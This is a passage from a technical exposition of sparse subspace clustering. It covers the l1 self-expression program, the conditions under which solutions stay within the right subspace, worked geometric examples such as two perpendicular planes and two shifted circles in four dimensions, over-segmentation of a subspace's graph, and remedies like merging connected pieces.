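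In the three-lines example, each point has a coefficient of 1 on its twin, so each pair has an edge of weight 2 and there are no other edges. The graph therefore has three connected components, one for each line. Spectral clustering can tolerate some incorrect edges, provided they are weak compared with the edges inside the groups.

The choice of solver can affect the clustering. Elhamifar and Vidal use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into simple updates and repeats them. They found that general interior-point solvers return many small nonzero coefficients, which make the clustering worse. Hashemi and Vikalo (2017), in *Accelerated Sparse Subspace Clustering*, describe the interior-point version as more accurate, but so slow even on small problems that they also used ADMM. These findings are compatible, because a solution can have a nearly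 minimal $\ell_1$ norm and still contain many small coefficients that should be zero.

### Reading the number of subspaces from the graph

Spectral clustering requires the number of groups as an input. If no edge joins points from different subspaces and the points of each subspace form a connected subgraph, the Laplacian has exactly $L$ zero eigenvalues, one for each subspace.

A single incorrect edge, however weak, is enough to make this count wrong. Suppose four points form two pairs, with an edge of weight 1 inside each pair. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correctly indicate two groups. Adding an edge of weight 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. There is now only one zero, although the large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups.

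With the eigenvalues in increasing order, *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* gives the estimate based on the largest gap as

$$\hat L=\arg\max_i\,(\lambda_{i+1}-\lambda_i).$$

This works as long as the eigenvalues that should be zero stay well below the rest. Von Luxburg illustrates the limits with numbers drawn from four bell curves. When the curves are narrow, there is a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue. As they widen and overlap, the gap shrinks until all the differences between eigenvalues are about the same.

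Researchers disagree about how serious this is for sparse subspace clustering. Soltanolkotabi and Candès drew ten random subspaces of dimension 20 in a space of 50 dimensions, with 80 points on each, and added noise at several levels. The largest gap gave the correct number of subspaces every time, even though the subspaces were far from independent. Elhamifar and Vidal call the estimate "often unreliable" with noise, and they supplied the true $L$ to every method in their experiments on videos and faces. The simulation is a favourable case because all its groups have the same size and dimension and no two subspaces are unusually close. Real data may not meet these conditions, so users normally supply $L$ or try several values.

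### Affine subspaces

For data on affine subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal add one condition to the program, that the coefficients of each point sum to one:

$$\mathbf 1^\top c_i=1 .$$

If the coefficients must sum to 1, a point on an affine subspace of dimension $d$ needs up to $d+1$ other points from the same subspace. Li, You and Vidal (2018) point out in *On Geometric Analysis of Affine Sparse Subspace Clustering* that adding this condition is equivalent to appending a coordinate of 1 to every point and running the ordinary program, because the equation for that coordinate requires the coefficients to sum to 1.

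Three points on each of the lines $x=-1$ and $x=+1$, at heights −1, 0 and 1, illustrate the effect of the condition. Without it, the representation of $(1,1)$ whose coefficients have the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is −1 times $(-1,-1)$, which is on the other line. That norm is 1, while the only representation using the other points on its own line, $2\,(1,0)-(1,-1)$, has norm 3. Scaling the points to length 1 does not help here, because it would move them off their lines.

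The condition rules out the incorrect answer, because its only coefficient is −1 and the coefficients must sum to one. It also gives the correct answer for the middle points. Coefficients that sum to one have an $\ell_1$ norm of at least 1, and the norm equals 1 only if none is negative. The point $(1,0)$ reaches this minimum as the average of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. No solution with norm 1 can include points on the other line, because an average that included them would have a horizontal coordinate below 1.

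The end points still go wrong. Rebuilding $(1,1)$ from its own line costs 3 as before, but

$$(1,1)=(1,0)+\tfrac12(-1,1)-\tfrac12(-1,-1)$$

costs only 2. The two points on the other line have coefficients that cancel in the horizontal direction and supply the missing height. Even so, the edges inside each line are strong enough for spectral clustering to separate the two lines. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with four points on each of two parallel lines: correct coefficients for the inner points, incorrect ones for the end points, and a perfect final clustering.

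Li and colleagues proved that this holds more generally. For a point strictly inside the region its group occupies, every solution uses only points from that group if and only if the group's affine subspace does not intersect the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the points outside the group. Corner points have no such guarantee, but their share of the data approaches zero as a group grows, if the group's points have a Gaussian distribution and its dimension stays fixed.

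For an inner point, all combinations with nonnegative coefficients have the same $\ell_1$ norm, so the program no longer favours sparse ones. Li and colleagues found that ADMM usually gave an inner point nonzero coefficients on every other point in its group. This helps the clustering because it connects the points in the group more strongly.

Whether the condition is worth including depends mainly on the ambient dimension. You, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Is an Affine Constraint Needed for Affine Subspace Clustering?*, studied affine subspaces placed at random. They proved that the program with the condition uses only correct points if

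$$n\ \ge\ d_1+\cdots+d_L+L-1,$$

and that the program without it needs just one dimension more. For two lines these thresholds are 3 and 4, so the lines $x=-1$ and $x=+1$, in a plane, fall short of both. For five subspaces of dimension 4 they are 24 and 25. In simulations, sparse subspace clustering found correct coefficients well below these dimensions, but the condition still helped when the dimension was low.

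Chong You and colleagues also tried both versions on real data. The condition consistently improved accuracy on videos with three moving objects, where the data had 57 dimensions on average. It made little difference on handwritten digits in 500 dimensions or photographs of objects in 1,024. It became more useful again when they shrank the photographs, in the extreme case to four pixels. The theorem does not explain the result on videos, because the version without the condition needs only 12 dimensions for three motions of dimension 3, and every video had at least 30. The researchers suggest that the motions are not well enough separated, whereas subspaces placed at random usually are.

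The condition is therefore a sensible default for data of modest dimension that may not pass through the origin. But it is a drawback with very large datasets. Solvers that included it could handle only about 10,000 points, whereas one without it had handled a million, according to You and colleagues.

### What the method needs

The $\ell_1$ program is convex, so it needs no initial guess. The final k-means step does start from a guess, but if the graph is good, its input consists of tight, well-separated clusters. The method also does not require the subspace dimensions as input, and these may differ from group to group. Once the groups are known, PCA on each one gives the dimension and a basis of its subspace.

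Apart from $L$, the main requirement is enough data on each subspace. *Self-Expressive Decompositions for Matrix Approximation and Clustering*, by Dyer, Goldstein and colleagues (2015), states the minimum as $d$ linearly independent points for a subspace of dimension $d$. Because no point can be used to reconstruct itself, the points left after removing any one must still span the subspace, which takes at least $d+1$ points. The method cannot find a line that has only one data point on it. If the data are noisy, the program must also allow some error in each reconstruction, and the user has to set how much.

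The points in each subspace must also be spread out. This is automatic on a line, where points of length 1 can differ only in sign, so each can rebuild any other with a coefficient of 1 or -1. But points on a plane can be poorly spread. Suppose all but one lie within 10 degrees of a single axis, and the remaining one is at right angles to that axis. The others can rebuild it only by cancelling most of their own length, which requires coefficients whose absolute values sum to at least $1/\sin 10^\circ\approx 5.8$. If points from other subspaces can rebuild it with a smaller sum, the program will use them instead.

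## When sparse self-expression chooses the right points

A self-expression is subspace-preserving if its nonzero coefficients fall only on points from the same subspace as the point it rebuilds. If every point's solution is subspace-preserving, no edge of the similarity graph joins points from different subspaces. Whether the $\ell_1$ program achieves this depends on how the subspaces are arranged and how evenly the points are spread within each. Several theorems give sufficient conditions, and the later ones allow closer subspaces but place stricter conditions on the points. All assume that the points lie exactly on the subspaces, and all but the first also assume that the points have length 1. A data point's "own points" are the other data points on its subspace, and its "foreign points" are the data points not on that subspace.

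### Independent subspaces

If the subspaces are independent, every solution is subspace-preserving, no matter how small the angles between the subspaces are or how unevenly the points are spread. The points in each subspace only have to span it.

Elhamifar and Vidal prove this by contradiction. Suppose the minimum-norm solution for $x_i$ has nonzero coefficients on points from other subspaces. The weighted sum of those points equals $x_i$ minus the weighted sum of points from its own subspace, so it lies in the subspace of $x_i$. It also lies in the joint span of the other subspaces. Because the subspaces are independent, these two spaces share only the zero vector, so the sum must be zero. Setting its coefficients to zero therefore gives another valid expression for $x_i$ with a smaller norm, which contradicts minimality.

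The proof uses only one property of the $\ell_1$ norm, that deleting nonzero coefficients makes it smaller. The $\ell_2$ norm has the same property, so this theorem gives no reason to prefer sparse solutions. A reason to prefer them appears only when the subspaces are dependent.

### Disjoint subspaces

When subspaces are dependent, a subspace $S$ can share nonzero vectors with the joint span of the other subspaces. Each shared vector $x$ can be written as a combination of points from $S$ or of points from the other subspaces. Elhamifar and Vidal proved that the program gives subspace-preserving solutions for every vector in $S$ if and only if, for every such $x$, the smallest possible $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients is lower with points from $S$ than with points from the other subspaces. If a solution did use points from the other subspaces, their combined contribution would be one of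 these vectors $x$, and replacing them with points from $S$ would lower the norm. Conversely, if points from the other subspaces can produce some $x$ with a norm no greater than the smallest achieved by points from $S$, then $x$ itself has a minimal solution that uses points from the other subspaces.

The convex hull of a set of points and their negatives is a polytope centred on the origin. The smallest $\ell_1$ norm of coefficients that produce $x$ from those points is the factor by which this polytope must be scaled to reach $x$. Geometrically, then, the condition is that the polytope of the other points in $x$'s own subspace reaches $x$ at a smaller factor than the polytope of the points in the other subspaces. In the earlier example of three lines 30 degrees apart, the first polytope is a segment that reaches $(1,0)$ at factor 1, and the polytope of the outer lines reaches it at 1.155.

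This condition is exact, but it compares two costs for infinitely many vectors. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore bound each cost separately:

- Let the columns of a matrix $Y$ be $d$ linearly independent own points, and let $\sigma(Y)$ be its smallest singular value. These points produce a unit vector $x$ with coefficients whose $\ell_2$ norm is at most $1/\sigma(Y)$, so their $\ell_1$ norm is at most $\sqrt d/\sigma(Y)$.
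- Let $\theta$ be the smallest principal angle between $S$ and any other subspace. A foreign point has an inner product of at most $\cos\theta$ with $x$. A combination that equals $x$ must have an inner product of 1 with it, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the foreign coefficients is at least $1/\cos\theta$.

Own points are therefore cheaper whenever some choice of $Y$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Y)>\sqrt d\,\cos\theta .$$

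The columns of $Y$ have length 1, so its smallest singular value is at most 1. The condition can therefore hold only if $\cos\theta<1/\sqrt d$, so $\theta$ must be more than 45 degrees for planes, 60 degrees for subspaces of dimension 4, and about 72 degrees for dimension 10. Subspaces that share more than the origin have $\theta=0$ and can never satisfy the condition.

The method works at much smaller angles than the angle condition requires, which is more than 60 degrees for subspaces of dimension $d=4$. Elhamifar and Vidal generated three such subspaces in a 50-dimensional space, each lying in the joint span of the other two. They set the smallest angle between the first and second, and between the second and third, at values from 6 to 60 degrees, and drew between 5 and 128 random points on each subspace. Averaged over 100 trials, the share of the coefficients' $\ell_1$ norm that fell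 on points from other subspaces and the share of misclassified points were both large when either the angle or the number of points was small. Both fell to zero when the angle and the number of points were large enough.

At small angles, adding points made the final clustering worse. The share of the norm on foreign points fell only slightly, while the number of incorrect edges grew.

### Inradius and incoherence

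The angle condition is strict because it considers every direction in a subspace. Soltanolkotabi and Candès showed that only a few directions matter, one for each data point. They find these directions using the dual of the $\ell_1$ program, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value.

For a point $x_i$ on $S$, the dual point $\nu_i$ is the vector in $S$ that solves

$$\max_{\nu\in S}\ \langle x_i,\nu\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\langle x_j,\nu\rangle|\le 1\ \text{ for every own point } x_j ,$$

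or the shortest solution if there are several. The dual direction $v_i$ is $\nu_i$ scaled to length 1. Two numbers then describe the difficulty of the problem.

The incoherence $\mu$ of the points on $S$ is the largest value of $|\langle x,v_i\rangle|$ over all their dual directions $v_i$ and all foreign points $x$, so it is large when some foreign point lies close to a dual direction. The inradius $r_i$ measures how spread out the own points are. It is the radius of the largest ball within $S$ that fits inside the convex hull of the own points and their negatives. It is near 1 when the own points cover all directions well and small when they leave some direction nearly empty.

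Soltanolkotabi and Candès proved that the solutions for all the points on $S$ are subspace-preserving if

$$\mu<\min_i r_i .$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. The smallest $\ell_1$ norm with which own points can produce $x_i$ equals $\langle x_i,\nu_i\rangle$, because the two problems have the same optimal value.
2. Any expression $x_i=\sum_j c_jx_j$, with own or foreign points, satisfies
$$\langle x_i,\nu_i\rangle=\sum_j c_j\langle x_j,\nu_i\rangle\le\sum_j|c_j|\,|\langle x_j,\nu_i\rangle| .$$
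For own points the factor $|\langle x_j,\nu_i\rangle|$ is at most 1. If it is strictly below 1 for every foreign point, then any expression that uses a foreign point has an $\ell_1$ norm greater than $\langle x_i,\nu_i\rangle$, so it cannot be minimal.
3. The vector $r_iv_i$ lies inside the hull, so its inner product with $\nu_i$ is at most 1. That inner product is $r_i\|\nu_i\|$, so $\nu_i$ has length at most $1/r_i$. For a foreign point $x$, it follows that $|\langle x,\nu_i\rangle|\le\mu/r_i<1$.

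A vector like $\nu_i$ is called a dual certificate, because its existence proves that no minimal solution uses foreign points.

Any data that satisfy the angle condition also satisfy the new one, and the improvement grows with the dimension. The angle condition requires the projection of every foreign point onto $S$ to fall inside a ball, whereas the new condition allows a polytope around that ball. The two shapes are nearly the same in two dimensions, but in many dimensions most of the polytope's volume is near its corners, outside the ball.

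*Subspace-Sparse Representation* (You and Vidal, 2015) expresses the same trade-off in angles. The covering radius $\gamma$ is the smallest angle such that every direction in $S$ lies within $\gamma$ of a data point on $S$ or its negative. The paper proves that sparse self-expression chooses only points on $S$ if $\gamma$ is smaller than the angle between $S$ and the nearest foreign point. It is also enough for $\gamma$ to be smaller than the angle between every foreign point and each of finitely many directions in $S$, those of the corners of the set that the dual constraints allow. Either condition guarantees this for every vector in $S$, not only the data points, and both also apply to orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one point at a time. *Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery* (Robinson, Vidal and You, 2019) shows that $r=\cos\gamma$,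 so the inradius and the covering radius carry the same information.

Users can't rely on these conditions to decide in advance whether to trust the method, because checking any of them requires knowing the correct groups. Even when the groups are known, checking the condition $\mu<\min_i r_i$ is NP-hard in general, though looking for a certificate for each point separately is much easier.

### Two perpendicular planes

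Overlapping subspaces are the hardest case, and a small example shows where they cause errors. Two perpendicular planes in three-dimensional space, one horizontal and one vertical, share the first coordinate axis. Each plane contains six points at distance 1 from the origin, at angles of 15, 45, 75, 105, 135 and 165 degrees from that axis.

The 15-degree point on the horizontal plane is $(0.966,\,0.259,\,0)$. The closest other points on that plane, allowing for sign changes, are the one at 45 degrees and the negative of the one at 165 degrees, which lies at −15 degrees. Both are 30 degrees away, so each needs a coefficient of size $1/(2\cos30^\circ)=0.577$, and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1.155.

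A combination of points from both planes has a smaller $\ell_1$ norm. The 45-degree point with coefficient 0.366 contributes $(0.259,\,0.259,\,0)$, which supplies the whole second coordinate. The remainder, $(0.707,\,0,\,0)$, lies on the line shared by the two planes. The vertical plane's 15-degree point minus its 165-degree point is $(1.932,\,0,\,0)$, so coefficients of $0.366$ and $-0.366$ on these two points produce the remainder. The $\ell_1$ norm is therefore $3\times0.366=1.098$, and the $\ell_1$ program returns this incorrect solution.

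The error occurs because a point may not be used to rebuild itself. Excluding the 15-degree point leaves a gap in the horizontal plane next to the shared line, so producing $(1,0,0)$ from that plane's remaining points requires coefficients with an $\ell_1$ norm of at least 1.115. The vertical plane still has points 15 degrees to either side of the line, and they produce the same vector with an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.035.

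The program chooses correctly for the other two points in the first quadrant, at 45 and 75 degrees. For each of the twelve points, the dual point has length 1.155 and the same direction as the point itself. Its largest inner product with a foreign point is 1.08 for the 15-degree point, 0.79 for the 45-degree point and 0.29 for the 75-degree point. The last two values are below 1, which certifies the solutions for those points. By symmetry, the program makes an error for four of the twelve points, the two nearest the shared line on each plane. The general condition fails for both planes because the incoherence, 0.933, exceeds the inradius, $\cos30^\circ=0.866$, but its proof still works for the other eight points individually.

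The solution can be correct even when a sufficient condition fails. Robinson and colleagues give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Under this condition, the certificate can also tilt out of the subspace, which changes its inner products with points from other subspaces but not with points in its own. Tilting cannot help the 15-degree point, because the vertical plane has matching points above and below the shared line, and a tilt that lowers the inner product with one raises the inner product with the other.

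Adding points does not remove the errors either. With any larger number of evenly spaced points on each plane, and the shared line again halfway between two of them, the two points nearest the line on each plane still get incorrect solutions. These four points make up a smaller share of the data as the number of points grows. Even with six points per plane, spectral clustering separates the planes perfectly, because the second eigenvector of the Laplacian is positive on one plane and negative on the other.

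### When the sparsest solution would have been right

In the planes example, the correct solution for the 15-degree point uses two points and the incorrect one uses three. Minimising the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the points used, would have given the correct solution. Minimising the $\ell_1$ norm gives the incorrect one because this norm also depends on the size of the coefficients, which can be large when the other points in the same plane are badly spread.

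Soltanolkotabi and Candès point to an extreme case of bad spread, like the earlier plane where one point lies at right angles to a line and all the others lie within 10 degrees of it. Rebuilding that point from the others takes coefficients whose absolute values sum to at least $1/\sin10^\circ\approx5.8$, and the inradius of the others is at most $\sin10^\circ\approx0.17$.

Suppose this plane lies in a four-dimensional space that also contains three foreign lines. Each line has a point 30 degrees from the isolated point, and the three points are arranged symmetrically around it in the two dimensions outside the plane. With a coefficient of 0.385 on each, their components outside the plane cancel and they produce the isolated point with an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.155. A combination that includes only one or two of the foreign points cannot produce it, because those components would not cancel.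 The sparsest solution therefore uses two points from the plane, while the $\ell_1$ solution uses the three foreign points.

The same difficulty arises in statistics: when variables are strongly correlated, regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty often selects the wrong ones. Extra data help only if some of the new points lie in the empty directions. Another thousand points within 10 degrees of the line would leave the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients at 5.8 or more.

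### Random points on fixed subspaces

To turn the general condition into one about subspaces, Soltanolkotabi and Candès assume that the points on each subspace are drawn uniformly at random from its unit sphere. The subspaces themselves can have any orientation. If all have dimension $d$ and hold $\rho d+1$ points each, the theorem requires every pair to satisfy

$$\operatorname{aff}(S_k,S_\ell)<\frac{c(\rho)\sqrt{\log\rho}}{4\sqrt2\,(2\log N+t)} .$$

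Here $\rho$ is the density of points, and $c(\rho)$ is a positive number that equals $1/\sqrt8$ once the density is high enough. The user of the theorem can choose a larger $t$ to get a higher guaranteed probability of success, which is at least

$$1-Ne^{-\sqrt\rho\,d}-\frac{2e^{-2t}}{\rho d(\rho d+1)} .$$

Affinity appears because the dual directions are also random. Rotating the points on a subspace rotates their dual directions with them, so if every orientation of the points is equally likely, every dual direction is too. The inner product of a random direction in one subspace with a random point on another is typically about $\operatorname{aff}/\sqrt d$, and taking the largest of all such products introduces a factor of $\log N$. The inradius is, with high probability, at least $c(\rho)\sqrt{\log\rho/(2d)}$. Both quantities shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, so the dimension cancels when they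 are compared, leaving a limit on the affinity.

The theorem therefore allows subspaces to overlap. Two subspaces of dimension $d$ that share $s$ directions have an affinity of at least $\sqrt{s/d}$, and this bound is small if $s$ is a small fraction of $d$. A random dual direction is rarely close to the few shared directions in a high-dimensional subspace, but it often is in a plane, which is why the perpendicular planes cause errors.

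With the theorem's constants, however, even one shared direction requires $d$ to be in the tens of thousands, whatever the density. The method tolerated much more overlap in experiments. Soltanolkotabi and Candès generated pairs of 10-dimensional subspaces in a 200-dimensional space, with 200 points on each subspace, and averaged the results over 20 datasets. All solutions were subspace-preserving with up to three shared directions, and the final clustering had no errors with up to six. Three shared directions give an affinity of at least 0.55, whereas the theorem would require an affinity below 0.01.

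A higher density also compensates for a high affinity in practice. In another experiment, three subspaces of dimension 20 lay in a 40-dimensional space, so any point on one could be rebuilt from points on the other two. With 65 points per subspace and a largest affinity of 0.9, the algorithm still found the right number of subspaces and assigned every point correctly.

### Random subspaces

If the orientations of the subspaces are random too, the guarantee becomes much stronger. The condition is

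$$d<\frac{c(\rho)^2\log\rho}{12\log N}\,n ,$$

and it ensures subspace-preserving solutions with probability at least $1-2/N-Ne^{-\sqrt\rho\,d}$. It follows directly from the condition on incoherence and inradius. The dual directions of one subspace and the points of the others are now random directions in the whole space of $n$ dimensions. With high probability, none of their inner products exceeds $\sqrt{6\log N/n}$. Requiring this to be smaller than the lower bound on the inradius, $c(\rho)\sqrt{\log\rho/(2d)}$, gives the condition.

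The dimension $d$ of the subspaces can therefore grow almost in proportion to $n$. The angle condition limits $d$ to a multiple of $\sqrt n$, because it requires the cosine of the smallest angle between two subspaces to stay below $1/\sqrt d$, and for random subspaces that cosine is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

The number of subspaces matters little, because it enters only through $\log N$. For subspaces of dimension 10 with density 100 (1,001 points on each) and $c=1/\sqrt8$, the theorem requires $n$ to be at least about 1,900 for ten subspaces and about 2,900 for a thousand. The thousand subspaces are far from independent, since their dimensions add up to 10,000.

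Simulations succeed in spaces of far lower dimension than the theorem requires. With ten random subspaces in 50 dimensions, Soltanolkotabi and Candès found subspace-preserving solutions for $d$ up to a limit between 7 and 10. For $d=10$, the theorem requires a space with almost 40 times as many dimensions. They put the discrepancy at a factor of 8 to 10, but for a version of the theorem in which $n$ tends to infinity and the density grows with $d$. With twenty subspaces in 50 dimensions and $4d$ points on each, the solutions were subspace-preserving when $d$ was below 10. For larger $d$, up to 25, incorrect edges appeared, but the largest gap between eigenvalues still gave the correct number of subspaces.

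These theorems are most useful for showing how success depends on angles, dimensions and density. Their constants are too strict to predict whether the method will work on a particular dataset. Their assumptions also poorly fit some of the data on which the method does well. Wang and Xu (2013), in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, point out that in videos of moving objects and photographs of faces, the singular values within each group fall quickly. The points therefore concentrate in a few directions instead of spreading uniformly. The angle condition does not explain the success on videos either, because the smallest principal angles between motions are below 10 degrees.

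Wang and Xu also note that subspace-preserving solutions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct clustering. They are not necessary because spectral clustering tolerates some incorrect edges, as it did with the perpendicular planes. They are not sufficient because the points of one subspace may form several groups with no edges between them.

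## Why one subspace can split into several clusters

The subspace-preserving condition forbids edges between points from different subspaces, but it doesn't require any edges within a subspace. Wang and colleagues point out that a graph with no edges satisfies it, as does one that joins the points of each subspace in separate pairs. Splitting the points of one subspace into several clusters is called over-segmentation.

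Over-segmentation can also cause errors in the other clusters. Suppose two subspaces each break into two unconnected pieces. The Laplacian then has four zero eigenvalues, so estimating the number of subspaces from the graph gives four. If spectral clustering is instead told to find two groups, it has to choose two eigenvectors from a four-dimensional space of equally good ones, and it may group a piece of one subspace with a piece of the other.

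### Why two and three dimensions are safe

In *Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011) asked when the points of a single subspace form a connected graph. They assumed the points are in general position, meaning no $d$ of them lie in a subspace of dimension $d-1$ and no $d+1$ lie on a common hyperplane, even one that misses the origin. This rules out cases like the twelve points on two crossing axes, which lie in one plane but split into two lines.

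Their proof uses the convex hull of the other points and their negatives. The ray from the origin through $x_i$ leaves this hull through one of its faces. The $d$ corners of that face are, up to sign, the points with nonzero coefficients in the solution for $x_i$. We call these corners the neighbours of $x_i$, and the set of their nonnegative combinations its cone.

If the cones of two points overlap, one of the points is a neighbour of the other. In some shared direction, one face is farther from the origin than the other, so at least one corner of the farther face lies beyond the hyperplane of the nearer one. The hull containing the nearer face leaves out only the point whose solution that face describes, so only that point can lie beyond the hyperplane. It is then a corner of the farther face, which makes it a neighbour of the other point.

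In a plane, each point's cone covers an arc of the circle of directions, and the point lies strictly between its two neighbours. Moving repeatedly from a point to its anticlockwise neighbour eventually goes all the way round, so the arcs of one connected piece cover the whole circle. The arcs of a second piece would overlap them, which would connect the two pieces.

In three dimensions, the cones cut triangles out of a sphere, and the triangles of one piece can leave holes. Nasihatkon and Hartley proved that every hole is smaller than half the sphere. There can't be a second piece, because it would have to fit inside a hole of the first. The rest of the sphere, which is more than half of it, would then lie inside a hole of the second piece, making that hole larger than the proof allows.

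### Two circles in four dimensions

From four dimensions on, the graph can split even when the points are in general position. Nasihatkon and Hartley's example starts with two circles in orthogonal planes and shifts the points slightly out of those planes:

$$(\cos\theta_k,\ \sin\theta_k,\ \pm\delta,\ \pm\delta)\quad\text{and}\quad(\pm\delta,\ \pm\delta,\ \cos\theta_k,\ \sin\theta_k).$$

Here $\theta_k=k\pi/m$ for $k=0,\dots,m-1$, and the signs take all four combinations. The negatives of these points complete the circles. Each shifted circle spans all four dimensions, so both circles belong to the same subspace.

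Take the point $x=(1,0,\delta,\delta)$. Its neighbours, counting negatives as points, are the two next to it along the circle and two with one shift reversed:

$$\begin{aligned}x={}&\tfrac12(\cos\theta_1,\sin\theta_1,\delta,\delta)+\tfrac12(\cos\theta_1,-\sin\theta_1,\delta,\delta)\\&+\tfrac{1-\cos\theta_1}{2}(1,0,-\delta,\delta)+\tfrac{1-\cos\theta_1}{2}(1,0,\delta,-\delta).\end{aligned}$$

The first two average to $(\cos\theta_1,0,\delta,\delta)$, which has the right shifts, but its first coordinate is slightly too small. The other two average to $(1,0,0,0)$, so they can make up the difference without changing the shifts, and no points from the other circle are needed.

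A dual certificate proves that this solution is the cheapest. Let $\nu=(1,0,h,h)$ with $h=(1-\cos\theta_1)/(2\delta)$. Its inner product with $x$ is $2-\cos\theta_1$, which is also the $\ell_1$ norm of the solution above. Its inner product with each of the four neighbours is exactly 1. For points on the other circle, the absolute value is at most

$$\sqrt2\,\delta+\frac{1-\cos\theta_1}{\sqrt2\,\delta}.$$

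With $m=11$ and $\delta=0.2$, this bound is 0.43. The values for the remaining points on the same circle are also below 1, so any solution that uses a point other than the four neighbours has a larger norm. The vector $\nu$ points in almost the same direction as $x$, and the other circle is nearly at right angles to both, so its points contribute little towards $x$ per unit of coefficient. The same argument that excludes points from other subspaces here excludes points from the same subspace.

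The example works for a wide range of $\delta$. For $m=11$, any value between about 0.03 and 0.68 keeps the bound below 1. With enough points and $\delta$ near the top of its range, some points on one circle lie very close to points on the other, yet no edge joins the circles.

The points in the exact construction are not in general position, because the four points with the same angle are linearly dependent. A small enough random perturbation removes such dependencies and leaves every point with the same neighbours, so the split also occurs for points in general position. Nasihatkon and Hartley give a similar construction for higher dimensions but do not write out the proof.

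### Merging pieces that span the same subspace

The two circles have no edges between them, but both span the same four-dimensional subspace. Wang and colleagues therefore repair the clustering by computing the span of each connected piece of the graph and merging pieces whose spans are equal.

On noiseless data, this gives the correct clusters if the solutions are subspace-preserving, no two subspaces are identical, and the points within each subspace are in general position, here meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. Rebuilding a point then takes at least $d$ others, so every piece has at least $d+1$ points. Any $d$ of those span the whole subspace, so two pieces have the same span exactly when they come from the same subspace. The procedure doesn't need to know the number of subspaces.

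With noise, no two spans are exactly equal. Wang and colleagues' version for noisy data takes $d$ random points from each piece and measures the distance between two spans by the sum of squared sines of their principal angles. It then merges the closest spans until $L$ remain, so the user must supply both $L$ and $d$.

They tested merging on two copies of the two-circle data, placed in four-dimensional subspaces of a five-dimensional space, with $m=11$ and $\delta=0.2$. Ordinary spectral clustering into two groups had an accuracy of 0.73 without noise and 0.77 with noise of length about 0.1 on points of length 1. Clustering into four groups and then merging them raised the accuracy to 0.99 without noise and 0.93 with it. Wrong edges carried little weight in either case, so the poor initial results came mainly from missing edges. However, this version of the repair requires knowing that there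 are four pieces.

The guarantee for noisy data is much weaker than these results suggest. It depends on $\sigma$, the smallest singular value of any set of $d$ points from one subspace, and the noise on each point must be shorter than $\sigma/32$ even in the most favourable case. Wang and colleagues believe that $\sigma$ shrinks exponentially as the number of points per subspace grows. $\sigma$ is zero for the two-circle data because the four points at each angle are dependent, so the guarantee doesn't cover their test.

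Some dependence on $\sigma$ is unavoidable if the noise can be chosen adversarially. Wang and colleagues show this with four points in a plane, at $(1,\varepsilon)$, $(-1,\varepsilon)$, $(\varepsilon,1)$ and $(\varepsilon,-1)$. Moving each point by $\varepsilon$ puts them at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$. Each point is now the negative of another, so the graph splits into two pairs that span perpendicular lines. If the same happens in a second plane, orthogonal to the first, the data lie on four mutually perpendicular lines. These lines can be paired into two planes in three ways, and the data don't determine which is correct. Wang and colleagues conjecture that random noise would allow a better guarantee.

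Li and colleagues consider merging unreliable in practice because it is very sensitive to wrong edges. A single wrong edge can join pieces from two subspaces, and the span of the combined piece then matches neither subspace.

### Links that are too weak

A connected graph can still contain groups of points joined only by weak links. In *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit*, Ackermann, Yang and Rosenhahn (2016) placed two clumps of points in the same plane, 2 to 20 degrees apart. The link between the clumps was as strong as the links inside them at 2 degrees, but almost negligible at 20 degrees.

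The coefficients in a plane show why. Suppose a point at the edge of a clump has one neighbour 2 degrees away and the other 20 degrees away, across the gap. The exact coefficients are

$$\frac{\sin20^\circ}{\sin22^\circ}\approx0.91\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sin2^\circ}{\sin22^\circ}\approx0.09 .$$

If both neighbours were 2 degrees away, each coefficient would be about 0.5. Allowing for noise weakens the link to the other neighbour further, because the near neighbour alone can reproduce the point to within 0.035. A program that tolerates an error of that size can give the other neighbour a coefficient of zero.

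Ackermann and colleagues found the same effect in three dimensions, where exact solutions guarantee a connected graph for points in general position. Two clumps of 20 points formed almost separate graphs when they were 45 degrees apart. A method that approximately minimises the $\ell_0$ norm also produced this effect, so the $\ell_1$ norm is not the only cause.

Their conclusion that successful clustering is then impossible is too strong, because even a very weak link keeps a subspace in one piece if the graph has no wrong edges and the user supplies the correct $L$. A subspace can split when wrong edges between subspaces are stronger than the correct edges across a gap within it, because spectral clustering tends to cut the weakest connections.

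The proposed remedy looks at the span of the points in each solution and adds other points that lie close to it. This strengthened the links across gaps, but the test used a single subspace. If another subspace were nearby, the extra points could come from it.

### Making the graph better connected

Merging repairs the clusters afterwards, whereas other remedies change the coefficients. One adds a row-sparse penalty to the $\ell_1$ norm:

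$$\|C\|_1+\lambda_r\sum_{i=1}^N\|c^i\|_2 ,$$

where $c^i$ is row $i$ of $C$ and contains the coefficients that all the other points place on $x_i$. The penalty favours matrices with few nonzero rows, so many points use the same few points and become connected through them.

The weight $\lambda_r$ is hard to set. If it is too large, the shared points may come from the wrong subspace. In the earlier example of three lines 30 degrees apart, the correct solution has an $\ell_1$ norm of 6 and a row penalty of 6. Rebuilding the two middle points equally from all four outer points raises the $\ell_1$ norm to 6.31 but lowers the row penalty to 4.32. This incorrect solution has the lower total once $\lambda_r$ exceeds about 0.18. If the $\ell_1$ solution is unique, a small enough weight leaves it unchanged, so the penalty does not help. There may be no intermediate value that connects each subspace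 without joining different ones.

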